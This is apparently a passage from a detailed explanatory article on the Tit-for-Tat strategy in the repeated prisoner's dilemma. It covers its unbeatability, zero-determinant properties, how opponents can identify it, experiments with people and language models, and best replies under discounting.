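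The protection can fail when each player has three moves to choose from. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has just played rock knows that Tit-for-Tat will play rock next. The player can therefore play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and win every round after the first. Duersch and colleagues construct another three-move game in which an opponent who cycles through the moves in order gains 8 points on Tit-for-Tat every three rounds, so the lead grows without limit.

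They also prove that in exact potential games the bound covers every rule that copies the opponent's last move if the opponent earned more in that round, and otherwise either copies that move or repeats its own. In the prisoner's dilemma this class includes Grim and AllD but not Tit for Two Tats or win-stay, lose-shift, which fits the results in the table. Rules that predict the opponent's next move and respond to the prediction lack this protection in many games, because an opponent can choose a favourable move and keep playing it until the rule adapts.

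### Strategies that tie the two payoffs together

Tit-for-Tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, a class that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. Such a strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, which the other player cannot change. The name comes from a determinant in the proof, which the player can set to zero by choosing the right probabilities of cooperating.

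*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that constrain the players' average scores whatever the opponent does. One kind holds the opponent's average at a chosen value between P and R. Another, called extortionate, keeps the player's surplus over P at a fixed multiple of the opponent's. Under the Axelrod payoffs, one strategy with a multiple of 3 cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. The opponent's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. With a multiple of 1 the two surpluses are equal, and Tit-for-Tat is one such fair strategy.

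The determinant isn't needed to see why. For each outcome of a round, the table compares Tit-for-Tat's payoff lead with the change in its cooperation from that round to the next.

| Outcome (Tit-for-Tat's move first) | Change in its cooperation | Its lead in the round |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 |
| CD | −1 | −(T − S) |
| DC | +1 | T − S |
| DD | 0 | 0 |

The lead in each round is T − S times the change in the player's cooperation. Cooperation stays between 0 and 1, so over a long match the changes average out to zero, and so does the lead.

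Other strategies also force equal payoffs. Under Press and Dyson's formula, a player can do so by copying the opponent's last move with some probability *q* and otherwise repeating its own. A lower *q* makes the player slower to respond, and the opponent's expected lead can reach (T − S)/*q*, which is 10 points under the Axelrod payoffs when *q* is one half. Tit-for-Tat, with *q* = 1, has the lowest bound in this family.

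In *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021), the physicist Masahiko Ueda connected the two lines of work by proving that in symmetric two-player games Tit-for-Tat is a zero-determinant strategy exactly when it is unbeatable. Ueda adds that it "can also never win". Earlier proofs for zero-determinant strategies assumed that the long-run averages converge. An opponent can prevent this by alternating between cooperation and defection in stretches, each three times as long as the last. In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026), Ueda removed this assumption by proving that the total expected departure from the enforced relation stays within a fixed constant after any number of rounds. For Tit-for-Tat the constant is T − S, the same as in the counting argument.

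Tit-for-Tat equalizes average payoffs exactly only if later rounds count as much as earlier ones. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that it can't enforce equality when players discount the future. The opponent's total lead is still at most T − S, but its average per round no longer falls to zero over a long match. AllD's lead, as a weighted average per round, is (1 − *w*)(T − S), where *w* is the discount factor. Under the Axelrod payoffs, that is 0.05 points when *w* is 0.99, 0.5 when it is 0.9 and 5 when it is 0.

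### What tied payoffs mean for a learner

If the two payoffs move together, a learner can raise its own payoff only by raising Tit-for-Tat's as well. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tit-for-Tat player as effectively removing itself from the game. The paper illustrates this with a learner that adjusts its strategy step by step to earn more from a fixed opponent. The learner ends up always defecting against most fixed strategies. It learns to cooperate against win-stay, lose-shift, but this can take a long time and the opponent's payoff may fall along the way. Against Tit-for-Tat, it quickly learns to cooperate, and both payoffs rise throughout.

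McAvoy and colleagues' main contribution is to extend zero-determinant strategies to stochastic games, in which the payoffs can change from round to round with the state of the game. In one example, a red and a blue player compete for coins of alternating colour, and taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player. They prove that a player can enforce a linear relation between long-run payoffs if its strategy meets a condition on pairs of successive rounds. In an ordinary repeated game, this means that the player's next move must offset the opponent's effect on the relation in the current round, as Tit-for-Tat does by copying the opponent's last move.

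They turned this condition into a training objective for an agent they call an enforcer, which learns from its own play and needs no cooperation from its opponent. They trained one on the prisoner's dilemma with the Axelrod payoffs against 100 randomly chosen opponents in succession. At the start, its opponents could reach a wide range of payoff pairs. By the end, the reachable pairs lay almost on a line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, as they do against Tit-for-Tat. The training objective specified only equal payoffs, so the enforcer learned the mechanics of Tit-for-Tat without being given the rule. They found a similar result in the coin game.

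However, aligned incentives did not guarantee a good outcome. In a harder version, one round of the prisoner's dilemma alternated with a series of rounds that paid nothing, and the enforcer faced a learner that was also training for its own payoff. Average payoffs rose across 100 runs, but in some of them the learner struggled even though the enforcer had already linked the two players' payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues attribute this to the learner's method, which does not always reach the best payoff. They tested only small two-player games in which neither player has a built-in advantage.

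### A bound on the gap, not on the score

Tit-for-Tat can match or nearly match its opponent's payoff and still score poorly. Against AllD it earns 99 points, only 5 fewer than its opponent but 201 fewer than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson point out that the long-run score of two Tit-for-Tat players depends on how they start. Both players can average 3 points a round, 1 point, or 2.5 in an echo. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* calls a strategy "defensible" if no opponent can outperform it in the long run, and lists AllD, Tit-for-Tat and Grim as examples. The paper also notes that such strategies do not necessarily succeed in a population where everyone plays everyone else.

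The bound also applies to each match separately. If AllD plays Tit-for-Tat for ten matches of ten rounds instead of one match of 100, it collects the first-round gain ten times and finishes 50 points ahead. In single-round matches, Tit-for-Tat is as exploitable as AllC. This matters in training, where a learner may play many short matches against the same teacher.

Tit-for-Tat also doesn't exploit opponents who would let it. Against AllC it earns 300 points in 100 rounds, where AllD would earn 500. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* treats this restraint as a possible weakness. Its third test for a successful strategy is whether the strategy earns strictly more than AllC when the two meet and mistakes are rare. If it doesn't, AllC players can spread through a population by chance, and defectors can then invade. Tit-for-Tat fails this test because it and AllC earn the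 same long-run payoff when they meet.

### What errors do to the guarantee

Mistakes by the opponent do not weaken the bound, since Tit-for-Tat copies whatever the opponent actually did. Its own mistakes do. Suppose that Tit-for-Tat makes the wrong move with probability *e*, and that the opponent defects in a share *d* of rounds. In the long run the opponent's average lead per round is

(T − S) × *e* × (2*d* − 1).

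With an error rate of 1% under the Axelrod payoffs, AllD gains 0.05 points a round on Tit-for-Tat. After 1,000 rounds it is about 55 points ahead on average, compared with 5 without errors, and its lead keeps growing. Against AllC, Tit-for-Tat pulls ahead by 0.05 points a round because it sometimes defects by accident. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately when errors are rare. But the gap grows slowly, and the collapse of cooperation between two Tit-for-Tat players lowers their scores far more.

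*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a search for strategies that avoid both problems. They had to be defensible, and two players using the same one had to return to mutual cooperation after rare mistakes. No deterministic strategy that remembers one round meets both conditions. Of the 65,536 that remember two rounds, eight do. One of these, TFT-ATFT, usually plays Tit-for-Tat but does the opposite after mistakenly defecting from mutual cooperation. Among strategies that remember three rounds, about seven trillion meet both conditions. One of them, CAPRI, accepts a single punishment after its own mistake, punishes the other player's mistake once and then goes back to cooperating. It defects in any situation its other rules do not cover.

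## Can an opponent work out what it is doing?

An opponent can quickly identify Tit-for-Tat, but usually only by defecting. While both players cooperate, Tit-for-Tat behaves exactly like a player who would never retaliate or one who would never forgive a defection.

Tennant and colleagues called Tit-for-Tat "interpretable", which could mean that the rule is short enough to state, that an opponent can infer it from play, or that an experimenter can trace a learner's behaviour back to a known cause. Interpretability research in machine learning usually studies the inner workings of neural networks, but Tit-for-Tat contains no network.

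A short rule can still be hard to infer. Tit-for-tat's rule is no shorter than those of AllC, AllD and Grim, and an opponent who never defects, for example, never sees the half of Grim's rule that covers what it does after a defection.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, it included 13 fixed strategies as opponents so that every model would face the same opponent, and one that did not adapt. Tit-for-Tat follows the same rule against every model, but its moves vary. AllD plays the same sequence against everyone, whereas Tit-for-Tat repeats the learner's previous move, so a learner that defects early meets a more hostile-looking opponent than one that cooperates. The experimenter can still attribute any difference between two learners to the learners themselves,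 because their moves completely determine Tit-for-Tat's.

### Why clarity might bring cooperation

Axelrod argues for clarity by starting with chess, where a player gains by keeping the opponent guessing because one side's loss is the other's gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player needs the other side to cooperate, and the other side has a reason to do so only if it can see that its cooperation will be returned. A very complicated rule can look random, which encourages defection because defecting is the better move in every round against a random player.

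Axelrod gives three reasons why Tit-for-Tat benefits from being clear. Players know that they may meet it, they recognise it easily when they do, and they can easily see that it is not exploitable. The entrants to the second tournament did know that they might meet it. Whether players recognise it easily depends on how they play.

### What a defection reveals

Suppose a player has cooperated for 100 rounds with an unknown opponent, which may be AllC, Tit-for-Tat, Grim or win-stay, lose-shift. All four would have cooperated in every round. If the player thought them equally likely at the start, each still has a probability of one quarter, and another thousand rounds of cooperation would not change that.

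A player can find out which strategy it faces by defecting once and then cooperating twice. The table shows how each opponent replies to these three moves and to a further defection.

| Opponent | Reply to D | Reply to C | Reply to C | Reply to a further D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | D | C | C | D |
| Grim | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

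The first two replies are enough to identify AllC and Tit-for-Tat. The player has to choose the third move before seeing the second reply, and cooperating is the better choice if the opponent is Tit-for-Tat. Grim and win-stay, lose-shift still look alike after the player has played D, C, C. A further defection separates them, because win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after mutual defection. A player who sees Tit-for-Tat's replies doesn't need that extra move.

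Against Tit-for-Tat, the probe earns T, then S, then R, where steady cooperation would have earned 3R. The price is therefore

2R − T − S,

which is 1 point under the Axelrod payoffs and 2 under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs. The sequence D, D, C separates all four opponents in three moves, and Leslie Downing's program began in much the same way by opening every game with two defections. But it costs 3R − T − P − S against Tit-for-Tat, which is 3 or 4 points.

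The probe loses few points against Tit-for-Tat because Tit-for-Tat forgives. Against Grim, the player loses 4 or 5 points during the probe and can earn at most P in every later round. A player who doesn't know which opponent it faces has to weigh that risk against the chance of finding an AllC player to exploit. In a long game, the player gains T − R a round by finding AllC and loses R − P a round by setting off Grim, so probing raises its expected score only if AllC is more than (R − P)/(T − R) times as likely as Grim. That ratio is 1 under the Axelrod payoffs and 2 under the others. A player who was already cooperating gains nothing by learning that the opponent is Tit-for-Tat.

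Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played alongside ten programmed strategies under the Axelrod payoffs. Google's Gemini models were more willing than OpenAI's to try defecting. In the run with the newer models and a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini averaged 21.9 points a match against Grim and 37.7 against win-stay, lose-shift, which is easier to restore cooperation with. Gemini played only 20 matches against each, and match lengths varied at random, so chance may account for part of the gap.

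A player also has to read the replies correctly. One of the programmed strategies in those tournaments, Prober, opens with C, D, C. If the opponent answers the defection with a defection, Prober treats it as uncooperative and defects for the rest of the match. Tit-for-Tat does this, so Prober gives up on an opponent that cooperates again in the next round. Prober earns 13 points in the first four rounds, one more than from steady cooperation, and then 1 point a round instead of 3. After ten rounds it has 19 points instead of 30. The version of Prober more common in the literature opens with D, C, C, exploits opponents that don't retaliate, and plays Tit-for-Tat with the rest.

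Telling Tit-for-Tat from its generous variant takes much longer. A Generous Tit-for-Tat player who forgives one defection in ten, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, usually replies to the probe as strict Tit-for-Tat does. The chance that such an opponent punishes every defection falls below 5% only after 29 defections. Against strict Tit-for-Tat, 29 separate probes lose the player 29 points under the Axelrod payoffs and 58 under the others. If the opponent forgives a third of defections, eight probes are enough.

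Tit-for-Tat is as hard to identify during mutual defection as during mutual cooperation. If a player keeps defecting, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and AllD all defect in return. The player has to cooperate once to tell Tit-for-Tat from the other two, which lowers their payoff in that round by P − S, or 1 point under either set of payoffs. In the next round Tit-for-Tat cooperates, while Grim and AllD keep defecting.

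One of the programmed players in the same tournaments made these inferences explicitly. It kept a probability for each of four types (Tit-for-Tat, Grim, AllC and AllD), updated them after every move, and played the best response to the most likely type. Six of the seven tournaments began with two copies of each of twelve players, and the best scorers gained copies over five phases. In the run with the newer language models and a 10% ending chance, the inferring player grew from two copies to seven, the largest gain of any player. It died out when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, because they lasted about 1.3 rounds on average, too short to learn much about an opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact numbers could easily have been different.

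### People facing programmed opponents

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists often had people play the prisoner's dilemma against a fixed programme. Axelrod cites two 1971 papers, by Stuart Oskamp and Warner Wilson, for the claim that Tit-for-Tat draws considerable cooperation from people. How much depends on what the person wants from the game. Kuhlman and Marshello (1975), in *Individual differences in game motivation as moderators of preprogrammed strategy effects in prisoner's dilemma*, sorted participants by whether they preferred to maximise the joint payoff, their own payoff or their lead over the other player, then had them play against AllC, Tit-for-Tat or AllD.

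| Participant's aim | Against AllC | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint payoff | Mostly cooperated | Mostly cooperated | Mostly defected |
| Highest own payoff | Mostly defected | Mostly cooperated | Mostly defected |
| Largest lead | Mostly defected | Mostly defected | Mostly defected |

People who wanted the most points for themselves exploited AllC and cooperated with Tit-for-Tat, as a player who had identified both opponents would. This doesn't prove that they had worked out the rule, because they may only have noticed that they earned little after defecting. Recognising Tit-for-Tat would not have given people who wanted to finish ahead a reason to cooperate.

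Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested what happens when people already know the rule. Participants played twenty games of ten rounds each. One group knew that in each game there was a 50% chance their partner was a computer playing Tit-for-Tat. This group cooperated more than participants who always played ten rounds with another person, who in turn cooperated more than participants who changed partners after every round. The experiment supports Axelrod's view that people cooperate more when they expect to meet Tit-for-Tat, but it does not show whether they could have recognised it from its moves.

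A stable partner matters even when nobody uses a fixed programme. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, describe an experiment by Danieli in which people played 300 rounds with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10. In the last 50 rounds, pairs who stayed together cooperated on 65% of moves, compared with 15% when four people swapped partners at random after every round. Swapping makes it harder to learn how any one partner plays, but it also removes most of the incentive to cooperate. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

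People are also good at finding weaknesses in programmed opponents. Duersch, Kolb, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Rage against the machines*, had people play against computers in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. Each computer followed one of five learning rules, and the participants did not know which. Many participants deliberately steered the computer towards choices they could profit from, and they exploited every rule except imitation, which copied whichever player had just earned more. Tit-for-Tat was not among the five rules, but imitation is closely related to it. Duersch and colleagues later proved that such rules are essentially unbeatable in many games, which explains why imitation held up.

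### Language models without further training

A language model can play a repeated game without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researcher describes the payoffs and the previous moves in the prompt and asks for the next move. Anything the model learns about its opponent comes from that text. A later section covers training that changes the weights.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had several models play ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The fixed opponents were AllC, AllD and a player who defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. After that defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again, which is how Grim plays. It did the same under nearly every rewording of the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate,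 it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It resumed cooperating when they told it the other player could make mistakes, much as people did in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues.

Another of their games shows that predicting an opponent and responding well to it are separate abilities. In it, two players score only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. The opponent alternated between the two options, and GPT-4 predicted its moves correctly from round 5 but kept choosing its own preferred option. It began to alternate only when the researchers had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. When they used this prompt in the prisoner's dilemma with human partners, mutual cooperation became somewhat more common.

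In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) elicited the models' strategies directly. They described one round's outcome under the Axelrod payoffs, using the neutral labels L and R for the moves, and asked for the next move. They asked about each possible outcome and the opening move 50 times each. Four of the five models always opened by cooperating, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. All five kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. Against Tit-for-Tat they would therefore usually cooperate throughout, without finding out whether it would have retaliated if they had defected.

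A single defection would cause most of the models lasting trouble against Tit-for-Tat. To restore mutual cooperation, a player has to cooperate twice in a row, the second time right after Tit-for-Tat has defected against it. These two moves complete the probe D, C, C. Four of the five models never cooperated after being exploited, so they could not complete it. The last column of the table shows what the elicited strategies would do against Tit-for-Tat after one accidental defection.

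| Model | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after exploiting the other | After one slip against Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Turns at defecting, 2.5 points a round |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | Mostly mutual defection, 1.7 points a round |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Mutual defection, 1 point a round |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 | A mixture of the first two patterns |
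| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Mutual cooperation after about eight rounds |

These outcomes assume that the models respond only to the previous round. A model given a longer history might infer that its own defection had started the retaliation. The elicited strategies also change easily with the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to try to get more points than the other agent, four of the five switched to AllD.

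Affonso's comparison used longer histories. The models played ten-round games, knew how long the game would last and saw every earlier move. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after the opponent had cooperated and after the opponent had defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat, for comparison | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
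| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

These rates combine all opponents and ten cooperation games, some for more than two players, so they describe a model's general habits rather than its play against Tit-for-Tat. Affonso reports that the models that reciprocate cooperated at high rates against Tit-for-Tat, while the habitual defectors played much the same way against everyone. Llama 3.3 70B looks like a generous reciprocator in Pal and colleagues' data and like the opposite in Affonso's. The two studies differ in the games, the amount of history shown and the randomness of the model's output, so a strategy measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

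Affonso's classification has the same inference problem that players face. It labels a model a grudge-holder, close to Grim, if the model usually cooperates after cooperation but does so less than 3% of the time after a defection. Tit-for-Tat meets that definition, since it never cooperates right after a defection. It differs from Grim only when a player who has defected goes back to cooperating, and the two rates in the table don't isolate that case. Gemini 3 Flash may therefore be closer to Tit-for-Tat than its label suggests.

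The most direct evidence on whether a language model recognises Tit-for-Tat comes from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). The study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents under the Axelrod payoffs. Its prompt included the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue, but did not identify the kind of opponent.

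The researchers split the model's reasoning for each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off and inserted a multiple-choice question about which of the five types the opponent was. They used the probabilities the model gave each answer as a measure of its belief at that point. They used a second question in the same way for its next move. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those after all of it.

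| Opponent | Correctly identified, before | Correctly identified, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| AllD | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Tit-for-Tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model play worse. Reasoning hardly improved the model's ability to identify Tit-for-Tat, and it halved the model's probability of cooperating, the best move against this opponent. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating earns 10 points on average, compared with 9.8 for defecting every other round and 7.3 for always defecting.

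In 94.6% of the Tit-for-Tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong type, it had identified Tit-for-Tat earlier in the same reasoning. In one game, the probability of Tit-for-Tat was close to 1 until the model reconsidered its own defection in round 3 and rejected the idea. Its belief about the opponent's type settled a median of 88% of the way through its reasoning against Tit-for-Tat, compared with 29% against AllD. The model tended to cooperate when it ended with the right type, but this correlation does not prove that the belief caused the move.

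Tit-for-Tat also became harder to identify as the games went on, partly because of the model's own play. The average probability the model gave to Tit-for-Tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections filled the history, it increasingly mistook Tit-for-Tat for AllD. Some of these errors reflect missing evidence rather than poor reasoning, because from round 12 the ten-round window no longer included Tit-for-Tat's opening cooperation, and ten rounds of mutual defection fit Tit-for-Tat, Grim and AllD equally well.

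Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested one fairly small model, and larger ones may do better. But a larger model that kept defecting would produce the same uninformative history. Cooperating once would have lost the model 1 point, but Tit-for-Tat would have cooperated in the next round, which would have ruled out AllD.

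## What is the best reply to Tit-for-Tat?

Cooperating in every round is a best reply to Tit-for-Tat if the learner's discount factor is at least 2/3 under the Axelrod payoffs, or at least 1/3 under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs. Learners with lower discount factors earn more by defecting, and a myopic learner does best by defecting in every round.

### A decision problem with two states

Tit-for-Tat copies the learner's previous move, so the learner's choice in each round determines what it will face in the next. This turns the game into a decision problem for one player. The state is whether the learner cooperated or defected in the previous round, which is the only part of the past that matters.

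| Learner's last move | Tit-for-Tat's move now | If the learner cooperates | If the learner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (or no move yet) | Cooperate | Earns R, and Tit-for-Tat cooperates next | Earns T, and Tit-for-Tat defects next |
| Defect | Defect | Earns S, and Tit-for-Tat cooperates next | Earns P, and Tit-for-Tat defects next |

A learner gains nothing by keeping track of more than this, such as Tit-for-Tat's own past moves. Jones and Zhang (2004), in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*, proved that if the opponent uses only limited information about the history, some best reply uses only the same information. They rewrite the repeated game as one that moves between states, one for each value of that information. They then apply an earlier result that a player gains nothing by using more than the current state if the other players use only that.

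Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, narrowed the search further for games without discounting. Against an opponent that reacts only to the learner's last *n* moves, at least one best reply depends only on the learner's own last *n* moves and never randomises. That leaves 256 rules to check when *n* is three, 16 when it is two and four when it is one, as with Tit-for-Tat. The four are always cooperating, always defecting, alternating and repeating one's own last move. A learner who opens with cooperation and then repeats its last move always cooperates, so there are three ways of playing to compare.

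### When cooperation pays

With a discount factor of *w*, the total payoffs from the first round on are:

- always cooperate: R/(1 − *w*)
- always defect: T + *w*P/(1 − *w*)
- alternate, starting with a defection: (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²)

A player who always defects gets T in the first round and P in every later round. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets T and S in turn, and each two-round cycle has *w*² times the weight of the one before.

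Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting if R ≥ (1 − *w*)T + *w*P, which rearranges to *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). It is at least as good as alternating if (1 + *w*)R ≥ T + *w*S, or *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Cooperation is therefore a best reply when

*w* ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

Axelrod's book gives the same condition for a population of Tit-for-Tat players to resist a newcomer using any other strategy. Under the Axelrod payoffs, the condition's two terms are 1/2 and 2/3, so alternation is the harder strategy to beat. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, both terms are 1/3.

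Below the threshold for cooperation, the best reply is either constant defection or alternating between defection and cooperation. Alternation beats constant defection when *w* is above (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 under the Axelrod payoffs and 1/3 under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs. Under the Axelrod payoffs, constant defection is therefore best below 1/4, alternation between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperation above 2/3. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, the best reply switches directly from constant defection to cooperation at 1/3.

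| Discount factor | Cooperate, either set | Defect, Axelrod payoffs | Alternate, Axelrod payoffs | Defect, 4/3/1/0 payoffs | Alternate, 4/3/1/0 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1/4 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 4.27 |
| 1/3 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 5.63 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 1/2 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 2/3 | 9.00 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 7.20 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 | 13.00 | 21.05 |

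Under the Axelrod payoffs, comparing cooperation only with constant defection underestimates the discount factor needed to make cooperation the best reply. At a discount factor of 1/2, constant cooperation and constant defection both earn 6 points, but alternating defection and cooperation earns 6.67.

Some of the experiments described earlier used continuation probabilities close to these boundaries. Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave their language model a 70% chance of another round, barely above 2/3, so cooperating was only slightly better than alternating. In the Payne and Alloui-Cros tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, the discount factor was 1/4. Constant defection and alternation each earn 5.33 points there and cooperation earns 4, so a model that defected against Tit-for-Tat was playing well.

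Machine learning papers often omit the condition. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write that a self-interested agent's best strategy against Tit-for-Tat is to cooperate at every step. They treat the discount factor as the chance that the game continues and assume that the game rarely ends, so the claim is reasonable in their setting. It fails if the chance of the game ending after each round is above 1/3 under the Axelrod payoffs or 2/3 under the others.

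### Why only one set of payoffs has a middle zone

Each time the learner cooperates, it lowers its own payoff in the current round and makes Tit-for-Tat cooperate in the next. The loss is T − R if Tit-for-Tat is cooperating in the current round and P − S if it is defecting. The gain is R − S if the learner cooperates in the next round and T − P if it defects.

Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, cooperating always lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 3 in the next. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 3*w* is more than 1, whatever happened before and whatever the learner plans to do next. This condition is the same in every round, so the best reply is either to always cooperate or to always defect.

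Under the Axelrod payoffs, cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting in a round where Tit-for-Tat cooperates, but only 1 point less in a round where it defects. A moderately patient learner therefore defects when Tit-for-Tat cooperates and cooperates when Tit-for-Tat defects, so the learner alternates.

A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending on their own move and the other on their opponent's. A prisoner's dilemma is additive when T + S = R + P, as in the 4/3/1/0 set. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, build on the result that in such a game there is always a best reply to an opponent who reacts only to the last move that makes the same move in every round. Their argument, for games without discounting, is that payoffs in an additive game depend only on how often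 each player makes each move, so any reply earns as much as a player who ignores the history and mixes the moves at random in the same proportions. That player's payoff is an average of what the constant strategies earn, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best constant strategy.

Alternation can be the best reply to Tit-for-Tat only if T + S is greater than R + P. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also worked out the opposite case, where a different middle zone appears. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, cooperating from the start is best and earns 7.5. But a learner that has just defected does better to go on defecting, which earns 5 from then on, than to return to cooperation, which earns 4.5. To regain Tit-for-Tat's cooperation, it must accept 0 points for one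 round instead of the 2 it would get from mutual defection. Returning is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least (P − S)/(R − S), here 2/3. With either of the two main payoff sets, a learner patient enough to cooperate from the start is also patient enough to return.

### What one defection costs

The totals above compare ways of playing a whole game, but many learning algorithms estimate the value of individual moves. The action value of a move is the total discounted payoff from making that move now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Usui and Ueda calculated eight action values, one for each of the two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Against Tit-for-Tat, these form four pairs of equal values, because Tit-for-Tat's own last move doesn't affect what it does next.

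At a discount factor of 0.9 under the Axelrod payoffs, the four values are as follows.

| Learner's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30.0 | 29.3 | 0.7 |
| Defect | 27.0 | 25.3 | 1.7 |

The 29.3 is the sum of 5 points for the defection, 0 for the next round, when Tit-for-Tat retaliates and the learner cooperates, and 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 for mutual cooperation from then on. The other values follow in the same way.

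Cooperating is better in both rows, so the learner does best by always cooperating, including during and after a punishment. Suppose the learner defects by accident in round 3. Tit-for-Tat will defect in round 4, and the learner might want to defect too, to earn 1 instead of 0. Doing so would earn it 1.7 fewer points overall. If it cooperates in round 4, Tit-for-Tat will cooperate in round 5, when the learner might want to defect in retaliation. That would earn it 0.7 fewer points overall, the same loss as from an unprovoked defection, so a patient learner has no reason to retaliate.

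The advantage in the first row is small. A learner who defects once and then returns to cooperation loses 0.7 points out of 30, or just over 2%. The general formula for this gap is *w*(R − S) − (T − R), so under the Axelrod payoffs it can never exceed 1 point, however patient the learner is. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is 0.97 points out of 300, about 0.3%. Grim leaves the same learner with 14 points instead of 30 after one defection, but the learner can find this out only once in a match.

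With the 4/3/1/0 payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is 1.7 points in both rows. That is still only about 6% of the total, but it is more than twice the gap under Axelrod's payoffs for the decision a cooperating learner faces every round. The smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator makes the lesson easier to see.

A myopic learner values each action only by its payoff in the current round, so it defects in both states, as it would in the single-round game. This choice is correct by the standard it was given, but it earns the learner 1 point a round for the rest of the game, when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

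### When the learner knows the last round

A known final round changes the best reply only slightly. If all rounds count equally, the learner should cooperate until the last round and defect only there. It should defect in the last round because Tit-for-Tat has no later round in which to respond. In the round before, cooperating gives up at most 2 points under the Axelrod payoffs, but it makes Tit-for-Tat cooperate in the last round, which gains the learner 4 points when it defects. In every earlier round, cooperating again gives up at most 2 points and gains at least 3 in the next round.

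The unravelling that destroys cooperation between two rational players does not happen here, because Tit-for-Tat does not defect just because the end is near. The two programs that defected in the last two rounds of Axelrod's first tournament gained nothing by doing so against Tit-for-Tat. Defecting only in the last round would have earned them 602 points instead of 600. The same applies to Affonso's ten-round games, whose length the models knew. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against Tit-for-Tat in round ten was the best move, so it does not indicate a failure to cooperate.

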